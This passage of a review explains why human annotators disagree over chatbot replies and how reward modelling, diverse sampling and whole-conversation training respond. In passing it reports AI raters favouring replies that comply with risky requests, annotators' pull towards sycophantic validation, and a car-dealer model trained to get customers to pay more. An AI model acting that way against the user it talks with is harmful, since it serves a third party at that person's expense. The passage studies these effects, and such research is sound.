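| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
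| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, fabrications and broken output | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One model described itself as robust and scalable, while the other printed a command prompt and waited. Both are fair readings. Style differed when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, which one model answered in 356 words and the other in 53. Refusals differed when a user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One model declined to discuss it, and the other called the idea fascinating. In an example from the errors class, one reply to a number theory question offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding primes that doesn't answer the question, and an annotator who doesn't know the subject could easily miss the mistake.

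Style and underspecification dominate largely because the prompts are open-ended requests, mostly from real users, who rarely say how long or how technical an answer should be. Zhang and colleagues classified over 75% of disagreements as involving such factors. But they sorted only the pairs that annotators disagreed on, and most pairs that people agree on probably differ in length too, so the table lists what annotators could have disagreed about, not necessarily what made them disagree. The labelling was also somewhat subjective. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

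### What reward models and AI raters do with a divided pair

Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two replies that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. One, trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores, scored the two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on which was better, 1.34 points apart when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 points apart when most called a tie. A language model trained against these scores would therefore get nearly as much reward for choosing a reply that only some annotators prefer as for choosing one they agree is better.

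Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't help the models distinguish pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. This is a little surprising, since a reward model trained on equal numbers of opposite votes for a pair should learn to score the two replies equally. The training probably didn't help because the models judge new pairs by general patterns, such as a usual preference for longer replies, that don't predict when annotators will disagree.

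A language model using the prompt from Arena-Hard, an automatic chat benchmark, named a winner about as often when people disagreed about a MultiPref pair (74%) as when they agreed (73%). It still named a winner in 43% of the pairs that most people had called a tie. When people had split between a reply that complied with a risky request and one that refused, the model chose the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In a separate test of AI raters with underspecified prompts, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while replies that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.9.

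These experiments date from 2024, but the next generation of raters was still reluctant to call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called ties on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. More recent results are better. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and AI raters compare research ideas, and GPT-5.6 Sol picked the opposite winner from a human on 10% of comparisons, the same rate at which two humans picked opposite winners. But the study ran each comparison in both orders and counted a tie if the two orders produced equal numbers of wins, so some of the raters' ties came from the procedure. It also didn't look separately at pairs that divide people.

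### Training a model to expect disagreement

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a bell curve for each reply, with a mean μ for its quality and a standard deviation σ for how much people's opinions of it vary. The difference between two curves gives a probability for every possible label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the curves until these probabilities match the annotators' actual labels. To find divided pairs, the team then computes

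$$|\mu_A-\mu_B| \;-\; \lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

where λ here is a weight chosen on separate data. A low value means that the replies are close in average quality, or that opinions of them vary widely, or both.

Such a detector is usually scored by how often it ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the standard Bradley-Terry model scored 0.46 and the new model 0.62, and both predicted individual annotators' preferences with 66% accuracy. On HelpSteer2, the best score was 0.65, from a version that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5. These scores are an improvement, but the detectors still get more than a third of the comparisons wrong, so they are better suited to flagging pairs for a person to check than to deleting them automatically. The paper uses the HelpSteer2 version in much this way,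 running it on WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' prompts, and then examining by hand the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's AI rater preferred the complying reply every time.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) identify a problem with this remedy in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted chance of each choice unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the spread is. In their tests, an ordinary model of this type did about as well as Bradley-Terry on standard benchmarks. When they trained on MultiPref, adding rough labels for whether each reply was bad, middling or good set the scale and raised accuracy on one benchmark from 73% to between 78% and 82%. Other AI models supplied those labels, so some of the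 gain may come from those models' knowledge. The problem applies less to Zhang and colleagues' own version, because its cut-offs between slight and strong preferences already set a scale.

### The same taste, a different errand

Annotators can disagree even when they have identical tastes, because the prompt doesn't tell them what the answer is for. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that in many and perhaps most comparisons, some missing fact could reverse a reasonable choice. One of its examples is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply covers vitamin C and the topping's invention in 1960s Canada, and the other covers sales and market reach. The first is better for a nutrition class, and the second for a business competition.

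In their model, people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with utilities that depend on the purpose, and somebody who doesn't know the purpose averages over the possibilities. Suppose that the right essay for the purpose is worth 3 units more than the wrong one and that β = 1. Two contractors who know the purpose each choose the right essay σ(3) ≈ 95% of the time, so they agree with each other 91% of the time. Now hide the purpose. One contractor thinks there is a 60% chance that it's the nutrition class, so for her the expected advantage of the nutrition essay is

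0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6,

and she picks it 65% of the time. The other thinks there is a 60% chance that it's the competition, and picks the nutrition essay 35% of the time. They now disagree 54% of the time, although neither has changed their mind about which essay suits which student. Learning the contractors' tastes would be no help here, because the missing fact concerns the student.

Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 11,000 of these reversals. Without the context, every model they tested was right about half the time, as the design guarantees. With a short description of the student's situation, GPT-4 Turbo reached 75%, and a much smaller model trained on such reversals reached 96%. Because a language model wrote the examples to be reversible, they can't be used to estimate how often missing context would reverse the preference on real prompts.

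### Age, ethnicity and politics

People also want different things, and HUMAINE is a large attempt to map these differences by group. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 participants in the US and UK through Prolific, the research-recruitment company where the three researchers work. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models, out of 28 in the study. After at least three turns (the median was six), the participant picked an overall winner or called a tie, then did the same for four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

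Age mattered most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Ranks can exaggerate differences, however, because many of the lower-placed models had scores too close to separate. Participants also chose their own topics, so older people may have ranked the models differently partly because they asked about different things.

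None of this identifies what a particular person wants. If 60% of younger users and only 45% of older users preferred one model, the gap between groups would be large, but a developer who gave that model to every younger user would still be wrong about 40% of them. HUMAINE has this limit because its statistical model represents a participant only by age, ethnicity and politics. Its 119,890 judgements cover five questions per conversation, so it has barely one comparison per participant. Some disagreements don't follow demographic lines. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health chatbots, attributes the experts' disagreements to their frameworks and norms rather than their demographics.

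### Choosing between equally good replies

Annotators sometimes disagree because they hardly prefer either response. If one says frozen rice keeps for a month and the other says four weeks, an annotator won't care which she gets. Without a tie option, she has to pick one anyway, and the next annotator may pick the other. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) used multi-turn data from three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and that data contained no ties.

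*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ties make up 30% to 40% of votes in three datasets from Chatbot Arena. Ties were about 37% more likely for very easy questions and 35% more likely for highly objective ones, but hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), however, finds that ties are more common when neither model clearly wins. The two results may be compatible, because Tang and colleagues measured closeness by overall ratings and Lee by head-to-head votes. In HUMAINE, people called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety, presumably because a chat about a topic like cooking seldom tests a model's ethics.

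Disagreement can look more serious when ties count as verdicts. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two human annotators gave the same verdict on only 44% of comparisons, but in most of the mismatches, one annotator chose a tie and the other had a mild or firm preference.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three replies to a prompt was acceptable, rather than which was best. Three people judged each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority, so a dataset that kept only the winner would have discarded a reply that most of the judges accepted. Chua and colleagues think such replies often reflect different and equally valid cultural viewpoints. The 79% figure doesn't establish this, because participants accepted 65% of replies overall, and if each judgment had been an independent draw at that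 rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern.

### How much is carelessness

Many practitioners would say that much of this disagreement is error and that the sensible response is to average it out. If each annotator has a 70% chance of spotting the better reply, a majority of five will be right 84% of the time. Keeping the conflict in the data can also do harm. The team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences taught early versions to rely on superficial cues such as text format, and that clear, consistent labels worked much better. (They also concede that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal.)

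People contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called a reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. They were judging replies to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case from the PRISM dataset, where one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

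Averaging removes such errors only if they aren't biased in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent ones did. Leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention fully explains the inconsistency, because annotators who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

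Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than mistakes. Their audit makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. An even split over the two necklace answers could reflect lasting tastes or four people who hardly cared, and the audit didn't include the repeated judgements needed to distinguish the two.

MultiPref's annotators judged an average of 225 pairs each, so even without exact repeats, a researcher who could link each person's choices could check whether the same people keep picking the longer reply. That could reveal a stable taste for length or format, but it wouldn't explain a disagreement over what one odd prompt meant, such as the request to be a database server.

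## A survey of 15,000 people and the narrow range of sampled responses

Even a dataset that records who chose what, and why, can't show that someone wanted a reply they were never offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one about healing taking time. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious user can only pick the least bad, and that choice looks just like a secular user's in the data.

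The reward-model loss only involves responses that appear in a pair. If no spiritual reply ever appears, the data fit equally well whether the reward model would score such replies high or low, and any score it later gives one is extrapolated from other kinds of text. The problem is milder when spiritual replies are rare but present. If 4% of replies are spiritual and the two replies in each pair are sampled independently, about 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ≈ 8% of pairs contain one spiritual and one non-spiritual reply, so a large enough dataset would eventually reveal the preference. How much this matters in practice depends on how rare such replies are and how many people want them.

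### Four replies to 60 everyday prompts

The team, most of whom work at Meta, had the polling company YouGov recruit 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it on race. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a set of 60, such as requests for productivity tips, a summary of the events of 2020 or help talking to one's mother. For each prompt, they picked their favourite of four short replies.

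One of the four responses was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers had the same model write other responses that varied along a chosen value dimension, then selected three by hand, one for each pole and one balanced. Professional translators put the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

For 70% of the prompts, the replies varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

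- **Traditional versus secular-rational:** religion, family ties and deference to authority at one end, and reason, individual choice and openness to social change at the other.
- **Survival versus self-expression:** economic and physical security at one end, and personal autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions at the other.

The team chose these after a smaller study with about 200 people per country, who also wrote the replies they would have liked. The other prompts were about gender roles or individualism and aren't part of the main results.

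Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression reply scored 1, a balanced reply 0.5, and a traditional or survival reply 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices. In every country, scores clustered around the balanced middle, but substantial numbers of people fell in each of the four quadrants. The countries barely differed, which the team attributes to the use of everyday, non-political prompts.

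Twenty-one language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, answered the same prompts freely. A GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced reply that people had seen, to place the models on the same scale. The judge matched the hand labels 80–84% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88–91% on the survival dimension. In English, almost every model fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

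### Where the 41% comes from

In the study's headline result, the models' English replies align with only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate this figure, Zhang, Milli and colleagues took the lowest score that the models received on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If both minimums were 0.6, someone with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 would count, but someone with 0.7 and 0.5 wouldn't. The figure doesn't mean that the other 59% would dislike what the models write.

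The analysis also leaves out every time someone chose Llama's default reply. People chose it 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. The team excluded these choices because the default reply usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. That is a fair reason, but the default reply seems to have suited many people, especially Americans. When these choices are included, scores shift towards self-expression, but many people in every country still fall on the survival side, and the traditional dimension stays balanced.

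The exclusion also leaves very few choices per person. Of the 20 prompts someone saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if they were equally common. Removing 61% of those leaves the average American with fewer than three choices per dimension. A person who picked at random among the three curated replies would have an expected score of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 after three choices. A population of such people would also cluster around the middle and spread into all four quadrants. Some of the human variety in the survey may therefore reflect inconsistent choices rather than persistent disagreement, and without repeated questions we can't tell how much. This noise doesn't explain why nearly all the models fall in the same corner.

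### Why raising the temperature doesn't fix it

A count that doesn't depend on the survey's participants gives stronger evidence that replies are missing. The team sampled sets of four replies, the most that annotators usually see, and counted how many sets contained at least one reply expressing a given value. Averaged across models, 15% of sets had a reply expressing traditional values and 30% had one expressing survival values.

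Making sampling more random, the obvious remedy, did not reliably widen the range of values. The team found no steady relationship between temperature and that range across temperatures from 0 to 1. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the model's score for that token and T is the temperature. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so less likely words come up more often, but different words can express the same values. When the prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o at temperature 1 produced four replies that all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) explains that independent samples can all land in the same high-probability region because nothing in the process discourages similarity.

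Sampling more replies would raise coverage only slowly. If every reply had the same independent chance q of being traditional, a set of four would contain at least one traditional reply with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴. Coverage of 15% implies that q is about 4%, and at that rate reaching 60% would take 23 replies. It would take more if some prompts almost never draw a traditional reply.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), another study of how similar models' answers are, collected 50 metaphors involving time from each of 25 models and reported two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of responses, but the weaver came fourth at 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and there was a long tail of rarer images.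 They accept that the answers are concentrated but object that nobody had measured how varied people's own answers would be, and the river is a very old human metaphor. Much the same objection applies to the five-country survey, since its participants chose among replies that a model had written. The objection matters less for a preference dataset, where the problem is whether the set includes a reply the annotator would have chosen.

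### Asking for all four replies at once

Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively-correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They instruct a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four together, so each can differ from the ones before it. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither. For the procrastination prompt, one of GPT-4o's new replies suggested working for just five minutes, and another defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

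Higher coverage doesn't prove that the replies are negatively correlated, because the instruction may also make each reply more likely to be traditional. Suppose that 60% of the new sets contain exactly one traditional reply and the rest contain none. Then 15% of all replies are traditional, and independent sampling at that rate would produce at least one traditional reply in 48% of sets. Either effect is useful to someone building a dataset.

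Other research gives some support for generating candidates jointly. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) found that this produced more varied answers than independent sampling while keeping their overall quality, though it tested only one set of maths problems. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* offers a more formal method, a determinantal point process, which weights each possible set of replies by the determinant of a matrix of their similarities. For two replies of equal quality with similarity s, the weight is proportional to 1 − s², so near-duplicates almost never appear together. The method still requires someone to decide what counts as similar. Under a general measure of meaning, two secular replies to the grieving user might count as quite different because one recommends a walk and the other a book.

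### What a wider choice does for training

The team then tested whether more varied candidates help a model learn a preference. They used opening prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset that records who made each choice, with 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. Each prompt came with one of three sets of candidates: replies sampled independently from Llama-3.3-70B, negatively correlated replies from the same model, or PRISM's original replies from 21 models (not the 21 in the survey).

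For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge picked the candidate that best expressed it, breaking ties at random. The team used those choices to adapt the model in four ways. Prompt-steering shows the model ten of the preferred replies as examples, with no training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the preferred replies. The other two methods train the SFT model further with either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies and learns from those that score above the group's average. The same judge then compared each adapted model's replies with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change.

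| Method | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively-correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-steering | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| SFT | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| SFT, then DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

These figures are averages over the four values and two sizes of Llama model. With DPO, the smaller model's win rate for traditional values was 81% after training on negatively-correlated replies and 56% after training on replies from 21 models. For self-expression, the win rates were 96% and 63%, so the method also helped with a value that the models already favoured. Negatively-correlated replies from one model gave a higher win rate than replies from the 21 models in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception was prompt-steering the smaller model towards survival values, where the win rates were 43% and 49%.

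The likely mechanism is that when all four candidates express a value equally, the judge's pick is random with respect to that value, so the model learns nothing about it. The paper's statement that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from independent samples is a little too strong, because the 21-model data did move the smaller model to 65% for survival values under GRPO. It is also unclear how much of the gap a much larger dataset would close.

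The GRPO comparison is less well controlled than the DPO one. Models trained on independently sampled replies tended to collapse, sometimes answering "no" to almost everything, so the team often gave them a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would also lower their win rates. The team used the same penalty for nearly every DPO run, and the DPO gap is the widest of the four.

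The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with hand labels on 86% of 120 test pairs for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival one. Its errors matter less here than one might expect because it both chose the preferred replies and graded the results. If a model can't learn even the judge's own preferences, the candidate replies are a likely cause. But the same design means that the win rates measure movement towards GPT-4o's idea of a value, and no religious user said whether the result was any better. One adapted model began its answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective", which a judge looking for secular-rational values might reward but a reader might find tiresome.

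### What the team released

Community Alignment, the resulting dataset, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Each comparison is a choice among four replies, so it yields three pairs. In the first turn, three of the replies are negatively correlated and the fourth is Llama's default. In later turns, all four are negatively correlated. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

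The dataset keeps much of what the usual format discards. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, enough to look for stable tastes, whereas PRISM's median is six conversations. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons, and they were instructed to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. Conversations run for two to four turns, and the annotator writes every message after the first. However, each judgement is still about the next reply, not how the conversation turned out.

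The overlapping prompts show how often different people disagree. The paper doesn't describe asking anyone the same question twice, so readers can't compare that rate with how often people change their own answers.

The annotators are less representative than the survey's participants. All of them needed some English, and the team failed to balance the group by education, though it did extract a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The instructions for generating the preset prompts ruled out politics, physical health and mental or emotional health, so the prompts that many people judged were unlikely to include a message like the grieving user's unless an annotator raised the subject.

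### Diverse in which respect

Zhang, Milli and colleagues chose their two dimensions in advance, and they acknowledge that their evidence for the new method is weaker than their evidence against the old one. If independent samples miss even these broad differences, they probably miss finer ones too, but a method that covers the broad differences could still miss the finer ones.

Nobody seems to have rerun the five-country survey, but a Stanford team has tried the sampling method on a different task. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) had six models write school maths problems and compared them with 1,477 from a published curriculum. Plain computation made up about 49% of the curriculum's problems and 81% of the models'. Prompts that asked for variety, including a request for 20 responses with "diverse instructional values", reduced the models' share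 to 64%, closing roughly half the gap. Problems that ask students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations stayed about as rare.

Measures of wording and meaning looked much better. With negatively-correlated sampling, Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems were on average no more alike in meaning than the human-written ones, by a standard similarity score. A dataset builder who checked only that score would conclude that the lack of variety had been fixed. The smaller open models gained less, and some became more repetitive in their wording.

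Community Alignment has a similar gap. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, some of whom helped build the dataset, graded replies on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). In 69.8% of the Community Alignment pairs they examined, both replies got the same grade, compared with 51.8% in Chatbot Arena and 39.6% in Anthropic's data. Asking for diverse values evidently produced few sets in which one reply pushed back and another agreed. When the grades differed, annotators chose the more validating reply about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two datasets. The lower rate is mildly reassuring about sycophancy, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the annotators' instructions may partly explain it.

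Ruth and Omar disagreed about how long the reply on frozen rice should be, and asking a model for diverse values might never vary the length. *FaST* (2025), a method for personalising models with little data, instead asked GPT-4o for four replies that differed in complexity, verbosity and tone. That would probably serve Ruth and Omar better but the grieving user worse. Because each set has only four replies, whoever builds the dataset has to guess which differences matter for each prompt.

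Candidate responses can also come from outside the model's usual range of responses. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned answers from a values survey covering 92 countries into synthetic preference data. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) used Reddit comments, chosen to contrast in sentiment, popularity and meaning. Even with real comments as options, the best of 17 models picked a community's favourite from about four only 40% of the time, and models did worst on small communities.

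The most direct remedy is to let people supply the reply they wanted when it isn't among the options. In the Meta team's exploratory study, participants who liked none of the options could describe what they wanted instead. Community Alignment's annotators had to choose one of the four replies. They could mention a missing reply in their written explanations, but the usual training losses don't use those explanations.

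## Training experiments that score the conversation instead of the next reply

Ranked pairs tend to undervalue clarifying questions, because a question only helps after the user has answered it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, give the example "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, without asking which sport the user meant, GPT-4 answered with the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Gemini answered with the American football quarterback Joe Burrow.

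Suppose two people send that message, one thinking of soccer and the other of American football. Either direct answer satisfies one of them, for a score of 0.5. If the model asks which sport they mean and then answers correctly, it satisfies both, for a score of 1.0. But an annotator who sees only the next reply compares a complete answer with a clarifying question, and may well prefer the answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why chatbots so rarely ask, though they didn't test the idea on human annotators.

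### Labels from one exchange later

Their alternative is the double-turn preference. The annotator answers each candidate clarifying question, reads what the model says next, and judges the candidates by whether they led to the expected answer. With k users, a clarifying question q scores

$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

where yᵢ is the answer that user i expected and ŷᵢ is the model's answer after user i has replied to q. The indicator 𝟏 equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. A direct answer gets its score the same way, except that everyone receives the same ŷ. When a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

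The rule penalizes the extra turn only when scores are tied. If 99 out of 100 users mean soccer, the clarifying question still beats the direct answer by 1.00 to 0.99, even though 99 people had to answer a question that didn't help them.

All the users in the experiment were simulated. The team took real Google queries for which annotators had already recorded answers, and treated each distinct answer as a separate user. A fine-tuned model played the users during training, and GPT-4 played them in the test. Of the 1,960 test questions, 788 had a single answer and 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The team scored the model with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of expected answers that it finds.

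Each model first learned by imitation to ask clarifying questions, and was then trained with DPO on pairs drawn from six candidate questions. The models differed only in how these pairs were labeled. The single-turn labels came from Starling, an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million ordinary comparisons.

| Starting model | F1 after imitation only | F1 with single-turn labels | F1 with double-turn labels |
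|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Training on double-turn labels beat training on single-turn labels by roughly 4 to 6 points, but looking ahead may not explain the whole gain. The double-turn labels used the known right answers, which Starling didn't have. For all three models, the gain was also larger on the unambiguous questions (about 7 points) than on the ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5 points), the opposite of what we would expect if the benefit came from telling users apart.

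One possible reason is that the simulated users already had the answers they were asking for. In a training example about the song "Ob-La-Di, Ob-La-Da", the clarifying question is whether the user means the primary composer or the co-writer. A simulated user with "Paul McCartney" as the expected answer can respond to that question, but someone who wants to know who wrote the song may have no idea. The team threw out simulated replies that contained the answer itself, but the remaining replies could still contain hints.

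Knowing when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could ask or answer asked 56% of the time and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 21.1 for always answering and 32.8 for always asking. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choices. It did better at recognising when its direct answer would be good enough (61.9%, against 55.4% for random choices).

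### Two faults in training on the last reply

The football example illustrates the first fault of next-reply labels, which is short-sightedness. Let s be the conversation up to the user's latest message and y a possible reply. What the user cares about is how the conversation is likely to end if the model gives that reply. Reinforcement learning has a name for this, the Q-value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(\text{finished conversation})\;\big|\;s,\,y,\ \text{then replies from }\pi\,\big]$$

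Here π is the model that continues the conversation and r is the score of the finished conversation. The Q-value is 0.5 for the direct answer about football and 1.0 for the question. A score for the reply alone could easily rank the direct answer higher.

The second fault is covariate shift, the mismatch between the conversation histories in the training data, which another model helped to write, and the ones the trained model creates. Suppose each of the trained model's replies has a 10% chance of taking the conversation somewhere the data doesn't cover. Before the fifth reply, 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of conversations will have gone outside the data, and the model hasn't been trained to recover from its own wrong guesses.

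Conversation-level labels fix the short-sightedness but not the mismatch. Fixing the mismatch requires the model to hold the conversations itself during training, with a person or a simulator playing the user.

### Comparing whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, replace the ranked replies with two complete conversations that start from the same context. Their example is a seller who opens with a very high price. That looks like a bad move by itself but may be part of a good strategy. Their method looks for the policy

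$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a judge prefers a conversation held by π to one held by π′. This applies Nash learning to entire conversations, so no rival can beat the solution more than half the time.

Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), approaches the solution by having the model compete with itself. In each round, it estimates how likely each reply is to lead to a conversation that is preferred to another of the model's own. It then raises the probability of replies that lead to preferred conversations, while pulling the model back towards its starting point. For an idealised version that stores a separate probability for every situation, Shani and colleagues prove that the gap to the solution is at most proportional to one over the number of rounds.

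A small language model played a teacher who didn't know the favourite way of learning of a student, played by another model. Gemini Ultra picked the better of two lessons. For the single-turn comparison, an AI rater picked the better of two replies, with instructions to consider their effect on the whole conversation. The fairest test uses the same training method, ordinary RLHF, for both kinds of label. In that test, models trained on lesson-level labels beat those trained on reply-level labels in 55% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion. The best version of MTPO beat reply-level RLHF 72% of the time at the smaller size and over 90% at the larger.

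The same AI rater supplied the preferences and graded the final lessons. Shani and colleagues defend this by saying the goal was to match the rater. That is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but it does not show whether any human student would learn more.

In a second experiment, a model played a car dealer and was scored on the sale price. Training it only on which of two sales went better produced an average score of 57.1, close to the 58.4 from training on the price itself. A higher score meant that the customer paid more, so a conversation-level label can serve someone other than the user.

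### Which turn earned the credit

Suppose Omar has two five-turn conversations about freezing food and prefers the second. A trainer can't tell from his label whether he preferred it for the opening answer, a later correction or the friendly ending. If all five turns contribute equally and independently to a conversation's quality, each turn accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the quality difference between the two conversations. The trainer therefore needs many more labels to learn about one reply than if annotators had judged that reply directly.

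REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose in *Regressing the Relative Future*, narrows this down by branching:

1. The model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. From that point, it writes two different replies, y and y′.
3. Both conversations continue separately to the end.
4. A reward model scores the finished conversations, giving r and r′.

Since everything before the branch is identical, the expected value of r − r′ is exactly the difference between the Q-values of the two replies. Training then minimises

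$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right]-(r-r')\right)^{2}$$

where π_t is the model that held the conversations, π is the updated model, and η sets how far one round of training can move it. Looking at a difference between two replies cancels an incalculable constant, just as in DPO. If the conversation after y scores 0.4 higher and η = 1, the loss reaches zero when y has become e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as likely relative to y′ as before.

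The turns after the branching point still add noise. On the same assumption of equal, independent turns, a reply at the third of five turns accounts for a third of the variation between its two branches, and only a reply at the fifth turn accounts for all of it. Branching also requires more replies from the model. With five turns and a random branching point, one comparison takes eight replies on average, whereas a single-turn comparison takes two.

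Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a 70-billion-parameter one simulating the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with the original model's in 500 test conversations. The baselines include versions that fix only one of the two faults. The table gives win rates for REFUEL after two rounds and for the baselines that use REBEL, the single-turn method REFUEL builds on.

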